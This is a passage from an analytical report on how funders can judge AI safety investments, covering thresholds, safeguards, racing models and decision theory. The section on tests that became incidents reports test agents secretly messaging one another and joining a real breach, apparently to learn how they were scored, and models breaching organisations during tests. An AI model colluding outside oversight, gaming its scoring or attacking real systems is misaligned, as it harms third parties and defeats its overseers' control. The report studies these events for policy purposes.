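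Companies have kept building larger models, so the EU's threshold also catches more of them. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. Lawmakers based the threshold on the technology of 2023. It can now be too strict, because it covers models that are no longer exceptional, and too lax, because it may miss a smaller model that uses most of its compute after training.

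Training computation thresholds still have some value. Ansari considers training computation a useful first screen, as long as regulators don't rely on it alone. EU lawmakers expected their threshold to become outdated, so they let the Commission change it and add other measures without a vote of the full Parliament. That power will probably be more useful than the original threshold, but only if the Commission uses it. The American threshold no longer has legal force because the Trump administration revoked the executive order that contained it. Campaigners who had worked for that threshold lost it because the president changed, regardless of how well it measured capability.

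### Safeguards that only the provider can run

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor AI, verify facts about it or enforce rules while people are using it. For 15 of them, he found that a major provider already used the underlying technology commercially.

These methods hold up against users with low or medium skills if the company running the model cooperates, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, although controls on the surrounding platform may survive. These findings are mostly one person's ratings of how ready each method is. A second rater scored seven of the 20 methods and gave five of them the same score.

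Provider-run safeguards depend on dangerous users having to go through the provider. With a new closed model, they do have to, until someone releases an open-weight model that can do the same things. If open-weight models trail by a few months, the safeguards delay misuse by that long instead of preventing it, and their value depends on how others use the time.

Suppose a new closed model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and an open-weight model can do it L months later. Hospitals start repairs immediately and need R months. If the provider's safeguards work perfectly, they remove

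L/R

of the period in which attackers could exploit the flaws, or all of it if L is at least as long as R. With a lag of six months and repairs that take ten, they remove 60% of it. If the lag shrinks to three months, they remove only 30%, although the safeguards themselves are as good as ever. Halving the repair time to five months would bring that back to 60%. A funder who expects the lag to shrink therefore has a reason to support Jackson's kind of resilience alongside the safeguards.

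If the hospitals do nothing, the safeguards only postpone the attacks. The safeguards keep more of their value against dangers from the provider's own service, such as an agent that misbehaves while working for an honest customer. Even there, reading models' written reasoning has become a weaker form of oversight, because that reasoning is now a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Privacy is another limit because, as Ansari notes, monitoring individual requests intrudes on users in a way that recording a training run doesn't, and the law on such monitoring is underdeveloped.

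Extending the safeguards to open-weight models is difficult. A government could require cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks do, but that wouldn't cover someone who runs a small model on a private computer. Ansari also cites an argument that restricting access to open-weight models without controlling hardware just moves the risk elsewhere.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. According to Mengesha and colleagues, any slowdown under the new policy depends on rivals taking measures that others can verify.

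The original promise made sense if Anthropic could build the necessary safeguards alone, or if competitors and governments followed its example. The company's own review cast doubt on both assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues stress competition, arguing that a company with duties to shareholders can't bear the cost of restraint alone. Companies also define their thresholds differently, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

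A promise to pause would do the most good in a race, when every company is tempted to skip precautions, but that is also when the promise is hardest to keep. In the foundation's running example, a funder who had counted on the promise would have expected it to help most in the racing future, where it was most likely to be abandoned. The new version of the promise works only if rivals restrain themselves and someone can check that they do. Like verification technology, it is useful mainly if there is an agreement.

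The work done to keep the promise has lasted better than the promise itself. Anthropic still has classifiers that block dangerous content, and staff who know how to test for dangerous abilities. Cheap safeguards with commercial uses plausibly survive competition better than an expensive promise, but one company's history can't establish a rule. Similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also voluntary and could be just as fragile as Anthropic's promise.

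Laws could replace some voluntary measures. California's transparency law for developers of the most advanced AI took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that a duty to report incidents relies on a government that can investigate a report, contain the problem and repair the damage. Political effort to create such a duty could be largely wasted if nobody funds the officials who would have to respond.

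### Preparing for a deadline that moved

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring or as safety components of products. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. It explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies that prepared early had assumed the authorities would be ready on time.

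The EU also changed some of the duties themselves. The last column below is an inference from the legal changes, not a measurement of what companies gained or lost.

| Subject | What happened | Likely value of early preparation |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The duties kept their original dates | Kept |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Employers must support it instead of ensuring a sufficient level | Training stays useful, but proof of a set level matters less |
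| Safety components | The definition now leaves out features that serve only convenience or efficiency | Lost its legal purpose for products that are no longer covered |
| Machinery containing AI | Most requirements will come through separate machinery rules | Partly transferable |

The National Law Review confirms that the duties for general-purpose models, including those for systemic risk, were not delayed. Machinery is a less clear case. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that some AI Act obligations will no longer apply to machines. But *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, from the law firm Steptoe, adds that the Commission has to write the relevant AI requirements into the machinery rules. A manufacturer that tested its AI and kept good records can probably reuse much of that work, but it may have to pay consultants again if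 it hired them to fill in forms designed for the AI Act.

The delay doesn't prove that early preparation was a mistake. Suppose a company can prepare now for €1 million, but will have to redo €0.3 million of the work if the EU changes the rules. If it waits and the deadline holds, it will have to hurry and pay €1.5 million. If it waits and the deadline moves, it will pay €1 million later. With p as the chance of a change, the expected costs in millions are

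prepare now: 1 + 0.3p; wait: 1.5 − 0.5p.

Preparing now is cheaper as long as p is below 62.5%. A company that put p at 40% would have been right to prepare, at an expected cost of €1.12 million compared with €1.3 million for waiting, even though waiting turned out to be cheaper. It could also have started with the reusable work, such as listing and testing the AI systems it sells, and left the forms until the standards were ready.

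### Is "capacity" robust or just vague?

People, skills and institutions seem to have kept more of their value in these cases than particular numbers, promises and forms. That fits RAND's list, but the pattern may only reflect how vague "capacity" is. The term can cover whatever turns out to be useful, so investing in it looks good in any future.

To stay useful across the British scenarios, the evaluation team had to test the reliability of products in Slow Burn, open-weight models without their safeguards in Open Frontier, and a deceptive AI during its training in Take-Off. Those jobs need different skills and legal rights, so a funder who calls all of them "evaluation capacity" has grouped several investments under one name rather than found one that works in every future.

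Suppose a foundation can afford one team of evaluators and there are three possible sources of danger. The scores are invented.

| Team | Closed models on sale | Open-weight models | AI used only inside companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests closed models before release | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Tests open-weight models | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Inspects companies' internal AI | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| "Evaluation capacity" (the best score in each column) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

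The last row describes a team that nobody can hire. If the foundation has to choose a real team first, it can't guarantee a score above 1. In general, for any set of options a and futures s,

maxₐ minₛ v(a, s) ≤ minₛ maxₐ v(a, s).

The left side is the best score a funder can guarantee by choosing before it knows the future, and the right side is the best it could guarantee by choosing afterwards. When an investment's label is vague, it gets credit for the right side, here 10, though the funder may get only the left side, here 1. The running example is open to the same criticism, because it gives evaluation capacity a gain in all three futures but doesn't specify what the evaluators do in each.

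A good reply to this objection is that teams can change their work. Suppose the danger lasts five years and the team that tests closed models needs one year to learn to inspect companies' internal AI. The team would score 1 in the first year and 10 in each of the other four, for an average of 8.2. If learning took four years, the average would be only 2.8. Capacity can therefore be robust if people can redirect it quickly enough. Sarma and colleagues' warning about the shortest timelines applies to retraining as well as to hiring.

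The crisis-preparedness pilot gives the objection some support. Mobilising government agencies did well under most of the rules, but it qualified in just 4% of scenarios when Mengesha and colleagues counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright. Containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%. That strict rule may undervalue coordination, though, because an ability can be necessary for stopping a crisis without being enough on its own.

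Their method can also make "capacity" less vague. They describe each ability as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "models". They then imagine a specific event, such as an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers that agency would need to shut the computers down. If a government can't answer these questions, it has a gap in its capacity, even if it employs many experts.

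A funder can ask similar questions of a team that offers evaluation capacity. The team should be able to name the systems it would test, explain what gives it access to them, and estimate how many months it would need to switch to another kind of system. If switching would take longer than the shortest timeline the funder takes seriously, the grant is partly a bet that AI will arrive later.

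## How do safety investments change the course of AI?

In the running example, the foundation's choice did not affect whether companies raced or governments reached an agreement. Real safety investments can affect both. A better training method can bring a product to market sooner, and a test that goes wrong can lead to an official inquiry. A future is investment-dependent if an investment changes its probability.

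### Safety work that makes AI more useful

A language model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use, because it may answer a question with more questions. Developers can fix this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed RLHF partly to make AI do what people intend, and it also made much better products. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) found that people preferred a model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI then used RLHF in ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months, as Sarma and colleagues note.

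RLHF almost certainly sped up deployment, but nobody can say by how much, because ChatGPT was also free and easy to try, and another company might soon have found a different way to make language models usable. Whether the faster deployment did more harm than good is harder to say. *Notes on risk compensation*, a 2024 forum post, suggests, without measurements, that RLHF may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. But earlier release also gave governments and the public more time to get used to AI while it was still fairly weak.

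Other safety work may be just as hard to separate from ordinary product development. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on a range of general tests into one capability score, then checked how closely results on safety tests followed that score. More capable models did better on many safety tests, including a popular test of truthfulness, but worse on others, such as a test for knowledge that could help someone make weapons.

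The correlation shows that progress in capability can look like progress in safety. It isn't evidence that work on truthfulness makes models more capable, since the effect may run only from capability to truthfulness. The more practical lesson for funders is that if results on a safety test improve whenever models get better, a grant to improve those results may pay for work that a company would have done anyway for its customers.

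### When safer technology leads to more risk

People may respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. In a classic 1975 study, Sam Peltzman found that American drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

*Notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to a single AI company. Outsiders do an amount of safety work S, and the company then chooses how powerful a system to deploy, C. In a simple version, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls as the system becomes more powerful and rises with safety work. The company values a good outcome at C + k, where k is how much better it considers a world without AI than a catastrophe. It therefore maximises

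e^(−C/S) × (C + k),

which gives C = S − k, or no deployment at all if S is below k. The table sets k at 10. The last column assumes that there is no benefit in a system more powerful than 30.

| Safety work | Power the company chooses | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance if power stops at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 47% |
| 80 | 70 | 42% | 69% |
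| 300 | 290 | 38% | 90% |

The first safety work does the most damage, because it makes deployment worthwhile. Aviation had a similar history. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements saved lives, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. The effect of AI safety work therefore depends on what is holding developers back. If it is mostly fear of an accident, they will offset much of any safety improvement by taking more risks, which they can't do if they are short of chips or customers.

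Overestimating outsiders' safety work can make matters worse. If the company in the second row believed that outsiders had done twice as much as they had, it would choose a power of 30 instead of 10, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall from 61% to 22%. The company might also cut its own safety work because outsiders were doing more. A press article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a 2026 model of the AI race in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. In such a race, a company that could rely on outsiders for safety would have a clear reason to move its own safety staff to work on speed.

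Competition adds a second reason to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

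If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses

s = μ / (en),

or full safety if that comes to 1 or more. The next table shows the chance of disaster that follows from the paper's formulas.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
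| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. Information increases the risk, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead.

The model has no variable for safety research, but it is easy to add two kinds with opposite effects. Suppose research halves how much full safety slows a team down. This is mathematically the same as doubling μ, which moves the race from the first row of the table to the last and lowers the risk in every column.

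Research could instead make carelessness less dangerous. In the original model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The next table shows the effect of lowering that probability for two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 that don't know their own or each other's capability.

| Chance of disaster with no precautions | Safety level the teams choose | Actual chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
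| 100% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 67% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 0 | 20% |

Safety research reduces the risk that each skipped precaution adds, so teams skip more of them. The overall danger rises until they have no precautions left to drop, and further research helps only after that point. In this race, research has to cut the danger of carelessness by more than half before anyone is safer than at the start.

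*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about rival states. In its model, two states compete to be the first to deploy a powerful technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, use a weaker version that it already understands, or gamble on the most powerful version it can build, which is also the riskiest. Making the riskiest version safer reduces the risk if the rivals are already using it. If they aren't, it does less good than expected and can even do harm, because it may tempt them to start.

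States that badly want to beat each other are more likely to be using the riskiest version already. A small advance in safety is therefore more likely to help in a bitter rivalry than in a mild one, where it may lead states to stop being cautious. This suggests that researchers should sometimes hold back a minor advance until they can offer a much larger one, or work on a weaker version of the technology that states could use instead. Holding back advances is hard in AI because researchers usually learn from one another's partial results.

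Helping a rival state catch up in the AI race could make the race either safer or more dangerous. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind has little chance of winning, it won't cut corners on safety unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the one behind is close enough to win by taking that risk, it will cut corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

A newer model is more favourable to safety research. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe two firms that can change speed at any time while safety advances at a fraction g of their top speed. There is no risk as long as the leading AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Suppose the yearly risk beyond that point is a constant λ, and profits grow at a rate m if both firms race. Both firms then do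 better by keeping pace with safety than by racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)m.

If racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, both firms prefer restraint once the yearly risk reaches 5%. If safety advances at 80% of top speed, they prefer restraint once the risk reaches 2%, because they give up less growth by keeping pace with safety.

Two firms that both prefer mutual restraint may still race, however, because over a range of risks each will hold back only if it expects its rival to do the same. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but it can't rule out racing when the risk is low, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. When the firms do hold back, they move at the pace of safety research, so speeding up that research also speeds up AI. A funder who wanted to give governments more time to prepare could therefore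 leave them with less, although the AI that arrived would be safe.

These models all assume that developers respond sensibly to the size of the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. But each unsafe choice also raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

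Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. In later rounds, which covered 338 people, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. People who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. If AI companies behave like this, safer technology won't make them much more reckless, and evidence that a rival is being careful will do more to discourage unsafe development.

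The study gives only modest support for that conclusion. The planned comparison of the two risk levels showed no difference, and the analysis of opponents and race position came only after that result. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit everyone.

Researchers still disagree about whether research that makes powerful AI safer reduces total risk. The theoretical case is stronger for making precautions easier to take and for reducing hostility between competitors. In both *Racing to the Precipice* and *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reducing hostility never increases the risk.

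### Forecasts that influence what they predict

Funding forecasts and scenarios is also a safety investment, and these can change the future they describe. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts of AI progress attract money and talent, which may speed up that progress, and pessimistic ones may slow it down by discouraging investment.

One example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It began as a description of what the industry was doing, but the industry's trade association then used it as the baseline for technology roadmaps, which allowed chipmakers, investors and governments to plan around the same dates. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace.

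A shared forecast could do the same for AI safety by helping researchers, regulators and infrastructure builders prepare for the same date. It could also encourage a race. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that people use talk of an AI arms race with China to justify abandoning safety thresholds that have governed dangerous technologies since the Cold War. The forecast of a race helps cause one if each side cuts its precautions because it expects the other to.

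Moore's law is good evidence that a forecast can steer an industry, but it gave chipmakers a precise target that they had strong commercial reasons to hit. A forecast that AI will automate research in 2027, by contrast, doesn't tell anyone how to do it. Investment and AI forecasts may also rise together because both respond to the same visible progress, in which case the forecasts themselves have little effect.

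If a frightening AI scenario persuades governments to act and their action prevents the catastrophe, the scenario will look wrong even though the warning worked. Nobody has measured how much any AI forecast has sped up or slowed development, so even the direction of the effect is unknown.

### Tests that become incidents

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began as OpenAI's test of how well its agents could hack. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored, so the test created the motive for the attack as well as the opportunity.

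In another case, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The companies then slowed some of their own work. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The incidents probably contributed to both decisions, but OpenAI had another reason for caution. Earlier in August, it had said it couldn't rule out that its next model would reach OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability. Anthropic's response also set back safety in one way, because some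 testing stopped.

Not every official inquiry was clearly a response to the Hugging Face breach. Senator Josh Hawley opened one in September that was specifically about the breach. News that the Federal Trade Commission was examining leading AI companies came out at the end of that month, but *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that this inquiry was already under way when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

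The causes of new rules are even harder to trace. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act could hardly have written it in the two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so the breach more likely affected the bill's timing and publicity than caused it to be written. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of other leading AI companies soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. The White House accord followed at the end of the month. All of this came after the July incidents, but AI was also rapidly becoming more capable, which could have led to the same calls even without the incidents.

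Mengesha notes that many researchers expect that governments will not accept strict and costly rules without harmful incidents or near misses first. The events of 2026 fit that expectation only partly, since the accord is voluntary and the federal bills were still pending in early December. Without the tests, a more dangerous escape might have happened later, from a product with millions of users. Nobody can check whether it would have, so people dispute whether the tests did more good than harm. It is much clearer that anyone who pays for tests of hacking ability should also pay to contain the agents.

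### Tools that make an agreement possible

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If both men meant it, they lacked a way to be sure that the other would keep to a pause. An investment that provides one could make an agreement both more likely and more effective.

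Restraint between rival firms depends heavily on how quickly they can detect each other's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. If rivals notice secret progress only after six months, a firm that cheats gains six months of work at full speed. Inspections that reveal the progress after one month would remove most of that gain.

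This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where more information makes disaster more likely. Teams in that model choose their precautions once and can't react to one another, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to take fewer precautions. In the newer model, a firm can slow down as long as its rival does and speed up if the rival cheats. Public information about capabilities is therefore more likely to help, and less likely to hurt, when rivals have some understanding with each other to protect.

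Even then, better monitoring doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't restart, and each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Each also suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If that suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until disaster, however good the monitoring is. If trust is high, two rational firms will very probably stop. At intermediate levels of trust, they might stop at once or race to disaster, and somewhat faster detection can make matters worse. Each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and faster detection reduces the downside of waiting. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

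States may also need something to trade to reach an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because both states do better by keeping it. But when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow. Inspection equipment would be of limited use to rivals outside that range.

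Mengesha points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency gave countries a standard way to classify nuclear incidents, and that international health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a set time. These systems let countries respond to an emergency without first arguing about definitions. However, they took decades to build and usually grew out of earlier disasters. With AI, we may not have decades to prepare or be able to wait for a disaster to learn from. Mengesha also expects companies to spend too little on this kind of preparation, because they would bear the full cost while everyone shared the benefit. Governments and foundations therefore have a good reason to pay for it.

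An agreement wouldn't remove every reason to take risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a racing model to the White House accord and separates three pressures towards speed: impatience, the harm that a disaster does to others, and the contest for the prize. Monitoring could weaken the contest, but an impatient company would want to move quickly even without rivals. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

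Nearly all of this evidence comes from models, which can't be tested against a binding international agreement to slow AI because none exists. The models support funding verification that works quickly between rivals with some trust in each other, but they don't justify assuming that half the improvement in monitoring will bring half the benefit. Before paying for equipment that cuts detection time from a year to six months, a funder should ask how far an unscrupulous company could get in six months.

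## Can an investment be tested when it helps decide which future arrives?

All the tests described so far rely on the rarely stated assumption that the funder's choice doesn't affect which futures are possible or how likely each one is. A department using the British scenarios asks how a policy would do in Take-Off, but not whether the policy makes Take-Off more likely. The foundation's analysts treated evaluators' legal access to models as outside the foundation's control, although evaluators who find something alarming may help persuade a legislature to grant that access. If the assumption is false, an investment can beat the alternative in every future and still leave the world worse off by making a bad future more likely.

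### Better in every column, worse overall

According to the dominance principle, people should prefer an option that gives a better result than the alternative in every possible state of the world. The principle requires no probabilities, so it is especially attractive under deep uncertainty. It can also lead to terrible decisions. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, discusses a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail the exam, so he shouldn't study. The student ignores the fact that studying affects whether he passes.

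Titelbaum also sets out an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* has a section called "Dominance, and a Fallacy". A country is deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons and knows its rival will make the same choice. The last column shows what a supporter of nuclear deterrence might believe.

| Choice | Value if war | Value if peace | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
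| Arm | −100 | 0 | 10% |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 | 80% |

War is less terrible without nuclear weapons, and peace is better without the danger of a nuclear accident. Disarming is therefore better by 50 points in both columns. But the expected values point the other way:

- arm: 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10
- disarm: 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30

With these scores, peace is worth 100 points more than war whether the country arms or disarms. Arming is therefore better only if it lowers the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points. The supporter of deterrence thinks it lowers the chance by 70. Someone who thinks it lowers the chance by 30 should want to disarm. The dominance argument leaves out how much arming lowers the chance of war, which is what they disagree about.

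The statistician Leonard Savage avoided such cases by requiring that the states of the world be independent of the choice. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". He lets people work with a small world that ignores some distinctions, because a complete history of the universe would be too vague to use. The foundation's table describes a small world, and its racing column ignores the distinction that matters here, between races that would have happened anyway and races that an investment set off.

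If dominance gives bad advice, a follower of Savage can reply that the analyst chose the wrong states. But *Lecture 3*, a set of teaching notes on causal decision theory, observes that Savage's framework has no good way to express the independence it needs, at least if independence is a matter of probability. His theory assigns probabilities to states, and a choice only determines the result in each state. A table of scores has the same limitation, so the foundation's table would look the same even if alignment research caused the race.

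Dominance remains safe if the investment doesn't make worse futures more likely. It is also safe if the investment's worst result is better than the alternative's best, because the probabilities then don't matter. Alignment research fails this stricter test because its worst score is 32, and the world can reach 70 without any investment.

### How far would the future have to move?

Suppose the foundation puts the chance of slow progress at 30%, of racing at 50% and of an enforced agreement at 20%. If its choice can't change those figures, the scores from the running example give these expected values:

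- no investment: 0.3 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 43.0
- evaluation capacity: 0.3 × 74 + 0.5 × 26 + 0.2 × 68 = 48.8
- alignment research: 0.3 × 71 + 0.5 × 32 + 0.2 × 66 = 50.5
- verification technology: 0.3 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 76 = 46.2

Alignment research is the best choice, and verification technology is the worst of the three investments. But verification technology might also make an agreement easier to reach. Let x be the probability it moves from racing to an agreement. A world with the technology scores 20 in a race and 76 under an agreement, so verification overtakes alignment research when

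46.2 + 56x > 50.5, which gives x > 4.3/56 = 0.077.

Verification is therefore the best investment if it moves more than 7.7 percentage points from racing to an agreement.

Alignment research could have the opposite effect, for example by making companies confident enough to race. Let y be the probability it moves from slow progress, where the world scores 71 with this research, to racing, where it scores 32. Alignment research is worse than doing nothing when

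50.5 − 39y < 43, which gives y > 7.5/39 = 0.192.

Although alignment research beats doing nothing in all three futures, it does net harm if it shifts more than 19.2 percentage points of probability from slow progress to racing. A funder might reasonably dismiss such a large effect. But a shift of 4.4 points is enough to make alignment research a worse investment than evaluation capacity.

The same reasoning works for any investment a. Write p₀(s) for the probability of future s without the investment and pₐ(s) for its probability with the investment. The total gain over doing nothing is

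Σ p₀(s)[v(a, s) − v(none, s)] + Σ [pₐ(s) − p₀(s)]v(a, s).

The first sum is the direct gain, and the fixed-future tests measure only this. The second is the steering effect, the gain or loss from making some futures more likely and others less. The direct gain from alignment research is 7.5 points. Shifting 19.2 percentage points of probability from slow progress to racing produces a steering effect of −7.5 points, which cancels this gain.

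The next table gives the break-even shifts, meaning how large a shift must be to change the ranking. Each row assumes that only the named investment affects which future arrives.

| Investment and shift | Effect of one percentage point | Change in ranking | Break-even shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: racing to agreement | +0.56 | Overtakes alignment research | 7.7 points |
| Evaluation: racing to agreement | +0.42 | Overtakes alignment research | 4.0 points |
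| Alignment: slow progress to racing | −0.39 | Falls behind evaluation capacity | 4.4 points |
| Alignment: slow progress to racing | −0.39 | Falls behind no investment | 19.2 points |

As with the earlier tipping points, the foundation only needs to know whether the effect is above or below the break-even. If all its advisers think verification technology would raise the chance of an agreement, and lower the chance of racing, by 1 to 3 percentage points, they can agree on funding alignment research. If their estimates range from 2 to 15 points, better evidence about the technology's effect on negotiations could change the decision.

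The advisers also have to say which future becomes less likely. If the extra chance of an agreement came from slow progress instead of racing, each percentage point would add only 0.06 to verification's score. Verification would then need a shift of about 72 points to overtake alignment research, but slow progress has only a 30% probability to begin with.

### Why regret misses the shift

Measuring regret doesn't solve this problem, because the analyst compares each investment with the best one in the same future. Alignment research has a regret of 3 under slow progress and 0 in a race. If the research turns slow progress into a race, its regret falls by 3 even though the value of the outcome falls by 39.

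With the original probabilities, the research has an average regret of 2.9. After a shift of 19.2 points towards racing, its average regret drops to 2.3, even though the research is now no better than doing nothing. For verification technology, regret has the opposite flaw of understating the benefit. When the technology turns a race into an agreement, its regret falls from 12 to 0, which reflects only 12 of the 56 points the world has gained. Minimax regret does not use probabilities, so it gives the same ranking however much they shift.

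To compare its options fairly, the foundation has to consider what would have happened if it had chosen differently. If a funder's research helped start a race, the funder shouldn't judge that research a success just because it was the best research to have in a race.

### Futures that leave out the decision-maker

One solution is to leave the decision-maker's own policy out of the futures, as the Government Office for Science did with new British policy. This suits a hospital's planning, because the hospital has to cope with whatever kind of AI arrives and has little influence over which kind that is.

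Testing a policy within a fixed scenario works less well when the policy is meant to change AI itself. The Government Office for Science reports that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm without government intervention, and that the right intervention could lead to better futures than those it describes. If so, the main benefit of a policy might be to lead the world out of the Take-Off scenario, and a test that assumes the world stays in Take-Off would miss that benefit. The office also expects that the future could move from one scenario to another, so a department could ask whether its policy makes such a change more or less likely. But the department would need probabilities for the scenarios to calculate a break-even shift, and the office deliberately gives none.

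Philosophers have developed a more general version of this repair. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, notes that Savage's theory gives the right answers if the choice has no causal influence on the states. The philosopher David Lewis defined such states as dependency hypotheses, each a full account of how the things a person cares about do and don't depend on what that person does now (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*).

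For the foundation, one simplified hypothesis is "companies race unless we fund verification, in which case governments reach an agreement". The scores in that column are 20 for no investment, 26 for evaluation, 32 for alignment and 76 for verification. Alignment research now has a regret of 44 points, up from zero in the old racing column. Dominance and regret both make sense again, because the foundation's choice can't change which hypothesis is true.

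The difficulty is that the table needs a column for every hypothesis, and four choices with three possible futures after each give 3⁴ = 81 hypotheses. The five British scenarios would give 625. Many hypotheses are absurd, such as one in which verification technology causes a race and doing nothing brings about an agreement. If the foundation applied minimax regret to all 81, alignment research would win with a greatest regret of 44, but only because it has the best score in a race. The analysts would have to remove the implausible hypotheses first, and at that stage they would disagree again about what causes what.

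Hardly anyone could directly estimate how much a foundation's grant would change the chance of a treaty. It is often easier to find one or two facts that the funder can't change but that determine how much influence the funder has. Suppose verification technology would shift 30 percentage points of probability from racing to an agreement if the main obstacle is that governments can't check on each other, and none otherwise. The technology then beats alignment research if the chance that this is the main obstacle is above about 26% (7.7/30). Diplomats may have useful evidence about that chance.

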